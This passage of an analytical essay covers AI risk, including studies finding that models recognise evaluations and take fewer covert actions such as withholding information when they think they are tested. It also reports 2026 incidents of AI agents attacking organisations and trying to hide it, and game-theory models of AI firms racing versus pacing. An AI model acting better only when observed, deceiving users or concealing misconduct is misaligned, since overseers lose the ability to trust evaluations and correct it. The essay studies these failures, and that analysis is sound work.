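### A subject that can recognise the test

Unlike an ocean current, an AI system may behave differently when it is being observed. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave AI models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

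Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to measure whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) looked for covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information from the user. Training OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against such actions cut their rate from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, they found that models took fewer covert actions if they thought they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the model believing it is in a test.

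Later results support the same conclusion. Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 says that the model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13 percent of conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026 and found no significant evidence of misalignment. It declined to give a formal verdict because the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think the results would prove much. These counts also leave out cases where a model recognises a test without writing that down.

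Suppose 20 percent of models have dangerous goals, and a test exposes nine out of ten of them. A model that passes then has a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous. If half the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, the chance is 12 percent. If they all do, it is 20 percent, the same as before the test. Better models are likely to be better at recognising tests, so a pass may be weaker evidence of safety as the stakes rise. Flaws in the temperature record can also mislead climate scientists, but the ocean's approach to a tipping point doesn't make those flaws worse.

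The Hugging Face agents, however, evidently knew they were in a test, since they were trying to find out how it worked, and they still attacked a real company. A model that knows it is being tested may hide misconduct when the test is about honesty, but may be more likely to misbehave when the test is about winning. Researchers can also look for evidence that is harder to fake, as Anthropic did by examining what happens inside the model, but these techniques are new.

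### One attempt, or many?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that no amount of testing removes the central difficulty. People can correct their mistakes only until AI is strong enough to overpower humanity, so the methods for controlling it have to work the first time on a system stronger than any they have been tried on. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach once it has left. They think strong systems will differ so much from weak ones that success with weak systems is a poor guide. This is Lohmann's zero-shot problem with worse consequences if the first attempt fails. Lohmann's answer is to have a very strong theory before the event, which Yudkowsky and Soares think AI research lacks.

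Paul Christiano had already replied to an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but argued that people can learn from experiments and failures before it. He expects a gradual takeoff in which weaker systems deceive people and exceed their instructions but do limited damage, so researchers can study those failures and test remedies.

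The events of 2026 support Christiano on the first point. AI systems failed visibly before they were strong enough for the failure to be final. Investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face attack despite the agents' attempts to hide it. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. It suspended outside cyber tests and some of its riskier training for several weeks.

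It is much less clear whether the remedies carry over to stronger systems. OpenAI's changes in August did not prevent the incident in September, and the model after Astra failed its own developer's tests. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares, although a few months is a short time to fix anything. The visible incidents are also a biased sample, because they exclude any system that hid its tracks successfully. Developers who train a model until the failures stop can't easily tell whether they have removed the cause or only the symptoms, and this is harder still when the model can tell it is being tested.

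Evidence from weak systems alone cannot settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about whether it applies to strong ones. Christiano's view would gain support if a remedy developed on one generation of models kept working on the next two or three, including in situations the models took to be real. Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if each generation needed new remedies, or if failures became rarer in tests but not in use.

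The time between a warning and the critical attempt also matters, because a gradual takeoff would leave room for many rounds of failure and repair, while a fast one might allow only one or two. The pauses after the incidents were voluntary, and OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which it judges for itself.

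## Does the threat of a shared catastrophe make rivals cooperate?

The AI companies that paused work after the incidents of 2026 did so alone, and their rivals were free to carry on. A company that slows down bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit if the danger falls. Countries that cut emissions face the same problem, which economists call a prisoners' dilemma. Each does better by leaving the effort to others, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Whether the threat of a shared catastrophe removes the temptation to leave the effort to others depends largely on how well the rivals know where the danger starts.

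### How a known threshold changes the game

In 2013 Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, published the main result, which is that countries can coordinate to avoid a catastrophic threshold if they know where it is, but collective action collapses if they don't (summarised in Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014, *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*). A laboratory game designed by Barrett and Dannenberg shows why.

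Ten players each have ten cheap chips, which cost €0.10 each to contribute, and ten expensive chips, which cost €1 each. Every chip contributed pays €0.05 to each player. The cheap chips stand for ordinary emissions cuts and the expensive ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air. If everyone contributes only their ten cheap chips, each player gains €4, but a player who contributes nothing while the other nine do this gains €4.50. Contributing is never in a player's own interest, but if nobody contributes, nobody gains anything.

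Now suppose there is a threshold, and every player loses €15 unless the group contributes at least 150 chips. If the other nine players contribute 15 chips each, a player who does the same pays €6, receives €7.50 and ends up €1.50 ahead. A player who contributes nothing receives €6.75, loses €15 and ends up €8.25 behind. Contributing 15 chips is therefore the best choice if the others do the same. If the others contribute nothing, contributing is pointless, because one player can supply at most 20 chips and can't prevent the catastrophe. The threat has turned a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination problem with two stable outcomes. One is much better for everyone, and players who can talk to each other should be able to agree on it.

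Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't change this. Doing one's part has a net cost of €5.25, so it is worth doing to avoid any larger loss. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, even a €10 loss justifies contributing.

Uncertainty about the threshold's position does change the incentive to contribute. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Each chip above 100 then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to every player. With the usual €0.05 return, each player gains €0.20 per chip. An expensive chip therefore brings the group €2 and costs €1, so the group should contribute all 200. But if everyone else contributes everything, a player who keeps the ten expensive chips saves €10 and loses only €2 on average. If every player does this, the total is 100, the catastrophe is certain, and even the cheap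 chips are no longer worth contributing.

A single planner who doesn't know where the threshold lies must weigh the risk of crossing it against the cost of avoiding it. Rivals face this problem too, but they also can't tell whose contribution would prevent the catastrophe.

### What players did

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students in Magdeburg play this game for money, with ten groups of ten for each version. The instructions didn't mention climate. Players first proposed a group total and pledged an individual amount, both non-binding, and then contributed. A computerised spinning wheel resolved any uncertainty.

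| Version | Average proposal for the group | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss uncertain (€10 to €20) | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain (100 to 200) | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

In both failures with a known threshold, a single player had fallen far short of a pledge. When the threshold was uncertain, only four of the twenty groups contributed enough to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe, at best 20 percent, and all four lost the spin of the wheel. Groups facing an uncertain threshold proposed more than those with a known one but contributed about half as much. Only 18 to 25 percent of their players contributed at least what they had pledged, compared with 98 percent when the threshold was known.

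The theory was too pessimistic in predicting no contributions under an uncertain threshold. Many players gave all their cheap chips. In the 2014 comparison, groups with no threshold contributed 49 chips on average, and groups with an uncertain threshold contributed 77. The threat of a catastrophe at an unknown point raised contributions, but not enough to prevent it.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) examines how precisely players need to know the threshold to cooperate. Keeping back one expensive chip saves a player €0.95 but adds 15/R euros to their expected loss, where R is the number of chips the possible thresholds span. Full cooperation is therefore stable only if 15/R is at least 0.95, so R can be no more than 15.8.

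The experiment involved 500 students. When the threshold lay somewhere between 145 and 155, four groups out of ten made certain to avoid catastrophe, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. When the range was 140 to 160, every group failed. The results for a known threshold and for the widest range match the 2012 results so closely that the two papers probably share data and aren't separate confirmations.

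Cooperation can withstand more uncertainty about the threshold when the potential loss is larger. If each player stood to lose €95 instead of €15, full cooperation would be stable even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Barrett and Dannenberg didn't test losses that large. In theory, rivals can cooperate without knowing where the threshold is, provided they stand to lose enough compared with what they give up by holding back.

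### Can an early warning restore cooperation?

If wide uncertainty destroys cooperation, a warning signal that narrows the uncertainty could restore it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, which could be anywhere from $0 to $240, players lost 90 percent of what they had left. Halfway through, some groups learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the more precise warning increased cooperation, and the resulting fall in catastrophes was not statistically reliable.

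Uncertainty did less damage over repeated rounds than in Barrett and Dannenberg's single round. Groups that never received a warning still contributed $101 on average, compared with $119 in groups that knew the threshold was $120. Cooperation may therefore have collapsed completely in the Magdeburg experiments partly because players had only one chance to act.

*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a harder test, in which the warning also brought bad news. In the experiment, 750 people played under similar rules in groups of five. Some groups began with a threshold of between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was actually close to 150. The table shows how many groups reached 150 tokens.

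| What the group knew | Groups reaching 150 tokens |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, from the start | 64% |
| Threshold of 100 to 200, from the start | 28% |
| Warned halfway that it was 135 to 165 | 28% |
| Warned halfway that it was 145 to 155 | 36% |

The warnings led players to contribute much more in the second half, but the warned groups did not reach 150 significantly more often than groups that had faced the wide range throughout. Cost also mattered, since reaching 150 took three quarters of what the players had. Over a third of the groups failed to reach it even when they knew the threshold, while every group reached a known threshold of 100. Climate science also cannot now offer a warning precise to within 10 percent for the Atlantic circulation.

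### From students to states

Games like these are good at isolating a cause. In the Magdeburg experiments, the groups differed only in what they knew about the threshold and the loss, so this knowledge explains the difference in their behaviour. The games can't show how much uncertainty states would tolerate, because that depends on real costs and losses. Hurlstone and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to match their tokens to the climate problem. Their players had equal funds, faced the same loss and found out the result when the game ended. Governments differ in wealth and exposure, answer to voters, and may leave office long before the loss arrives.

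Real climate negotiations resemble the version of the game with an uncertain threshold. In 2009, countries agreed that warming should stay below 2°C, then pledged cuts that were too small to achieve it. Barrett and Dannenberg regard this as consistent with their results, though ordinary free-riding on gradual warming would explain it just as well. They cite a threshold for the polar ice sheets somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Countries acting together would aim for 350, while in the model, countries acting separately could pass 550.

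States can also punish countries that don't cooperate in ways the players couldn't. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. This made joining worthwhile for each country as long as enough others joined, whether or not anyone knew how much damage the ozone layer could take. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend punishments like this over relying on fear of the threshold.

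### Two AI companies and a moving threshold

Applied to AI, the most favourable case is one in which everybody can see the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, analyse it for two firms that each choose how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety, which stands for alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety level. Above it, both firms face a state hazard that can rise with the distance, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Each firm's profit is

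e^(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. Getting ahead therefore pays, but both firms also earn more if they advance together.

The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. Their choice depends on how the hazard λ compares with two cutoffs. The lower one, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra profit growth both firms get from racing together. The upper one, (1 − g)α, is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone.

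Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 20 percent. Safety advances at half the full speed of development, and the firms discount future profits at 25 percent a year. The cutoff hazards are then 10 and 20 percent a year. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the results below, in multiples of current annual profit.

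| Hazard per year | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Stable outcome if capabilities are visible | Longest time a firm can hide its progress without ending pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing | Pacing impossible |
| 11% | 6.3 | 6.7 | Either | 8 months |
| 15% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Either | 4 years |
| 25% | 3.3 | 6.7 | Pacing | No limit |

At a hazard of 5 percent, both firms race and prefer that outcome, although the chance of disaster within ten years is 39 percent. They count only their lost profits, not the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about wider losses would find it easier to hold back. At 11 or 15 percent, the firms face a coordination problem like the one in Barrett's game. Both would rather that neither raced, but each will race if it expects the other to. At 25 percent, mutual racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains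 by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps pace with safety then gives up less. If safety advanced at 90 percent of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 4 percent a year. If both firms are already above the safety level and the hazard is 15 percent, they will stop to let safety catch up only if that takes less than about fifteen months, and otherwise both will race. A shared wish to avoid disaster may therefore achieve nothing if they start too late.

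The last column of the table concerns secrecy. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may find out late that someone has sped up. By then the faster firm has a lead it will keep even if the rival starts racing too. The longer the delay, the more tempting it is to speed up. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator such as METR inside each company, which would shorten the delay. In their model, this makes restraint possible at lower hazards, but no amount of transparency helps at a hazard of 5 percent.

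### How much of the race is a contest?

Without a threshold, the companies have no line to agree on. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this case using the development scenario from the earlier work on risk ceilings, in which the hazard builds up gradually. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one destroys the value of all three.

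The racing companies spend 50 percent, which reproduces that scenario's 18-month dangerous period and 75 percent risk. If a single rule set the same share for all three to maximise their joint profits, the share would be 0.06 percent, the dangerous period would last 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent. The gap exists even though every company would lose everything in a catastrophe.

Companies race for two reasons. Each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and each wants to arrive early to improve its odds of winning a commercial prize. Gan measures the strength of these reasons by how much hazard a month's delay must remove before a company will accept it. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes 0.25 percentage points of hazard, enough to cover the monthly discount rate. A racing company requires 8.25 points. Of that, 0.5 comes from ignoring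 the others' share of the hazard and 7.5 from the contest.

| | Chance of catastrophe, main scenario | Chance of catastrophe, lower-risk scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 75% | 25% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 12% | about 10% |
| Racing, but each company counts all the hazard it adds | 33% | about 8% |
| Common rule | 6% | 4% |

In the main scenario, removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if the companies already count all the hazard they add, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 percent. The effects of the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other, since a company that counts a third of the hazard in effect triples the weight of every gain from speed. Averaged over both orders of removing these two causes, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap in the main scenario and 44 percent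 in the lower-risk one.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies would choose to spend 50 percent, so the contest has to explain whatever the shared risk can't. The companies in the model also can't change their speed in response to each other. Still, the paper shows that ignoring part of a shared risk doesn't by itself explain racing that fast, so a policy that only made companies more aware of the danger would leave much of the incentive to race in place.

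Restraint by a single company achieves little in the model. If one of the three adopts the common rule's share, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. Gan also considers the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed. If audits led every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the companies would respond by racing faster, and the risk would still be 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent. Publishing every finding immediately would also end the race, because nobody could get ahead, but Gan points out that real releases come late and reach foreign rivals too.

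### Nobody knows where AI's threshold is

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see the safety threshold and know there is no danger below it. Nobody has this knowledge about real AI systems. The thresholds in companies' safety frameworks mark what a model can do, not the point at which people would lose control of it. People don't agree that there is a threshold, and those with the lowest estimates of the danger have no reason to make sacrifices to avoid it.

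In the Magdeburg game, doubt about whether the threshold exists would have the same effect as a smaller loss. A player who thinks the threshold is real with probability q should contribute if 15q is more than 5.25, which means q is above 35 percent. Cooperation therefore survives if everyone has mild doubts. Disagreement is more damaging. If two of the ten players are sure there is no threshold, the other eight can still reach 150 by contributing about 19 chips each, and they gain by doing so. If three are sure, the other seven cannot reach 150 because they have only 140 chips between them.

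Sceptics are a bigger obstacle to cooperation on AI than on climate change. Countries that take climate change seriously can cut their emissions further to make up for one that doesn't, but a careful AI company can't make a reckless one's system less capable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the more capable firm. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 5 percent a year and its rival believes it is 15 percent. Under the cutoffs above, the sceptical firm will race whatever its rival does. The worried firm would pace itself if its rival shared its view, but it does better by racing if its rival never slows down. It would hold back alone only if it thought the hazard was above 20 percent.

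A larger loss, by contrast, allows cooperation to survive greater uncertainty. Someone who believes in the threshold and expects to die if anyone crosses it has far more at stake than €15. But the people who run AI companies may weigh their own survival differently from how a firm weighs its profits, and neither Fudenberg and Koh nor Gan models this. A very large loss also has little effect on someone who puts its probability close to zero.

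Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support for Dario Amodei's call to slow down. The experiments are a reason to give such statements little weight, because players who didn't know the threshold's location proposed the highest targets and kept the fewest pledges.

An enforced agreement would rely less on beliefs about the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China through the threat of sabotaging a rival's data centres. Like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, such a threat would punish anyone who exceeded a limit the parties had chosen, so even a party that doubted the threshold would have a reason to comply. It would work only if each side could detect the other's violations, and AI development is easier to hide than a country's trade.
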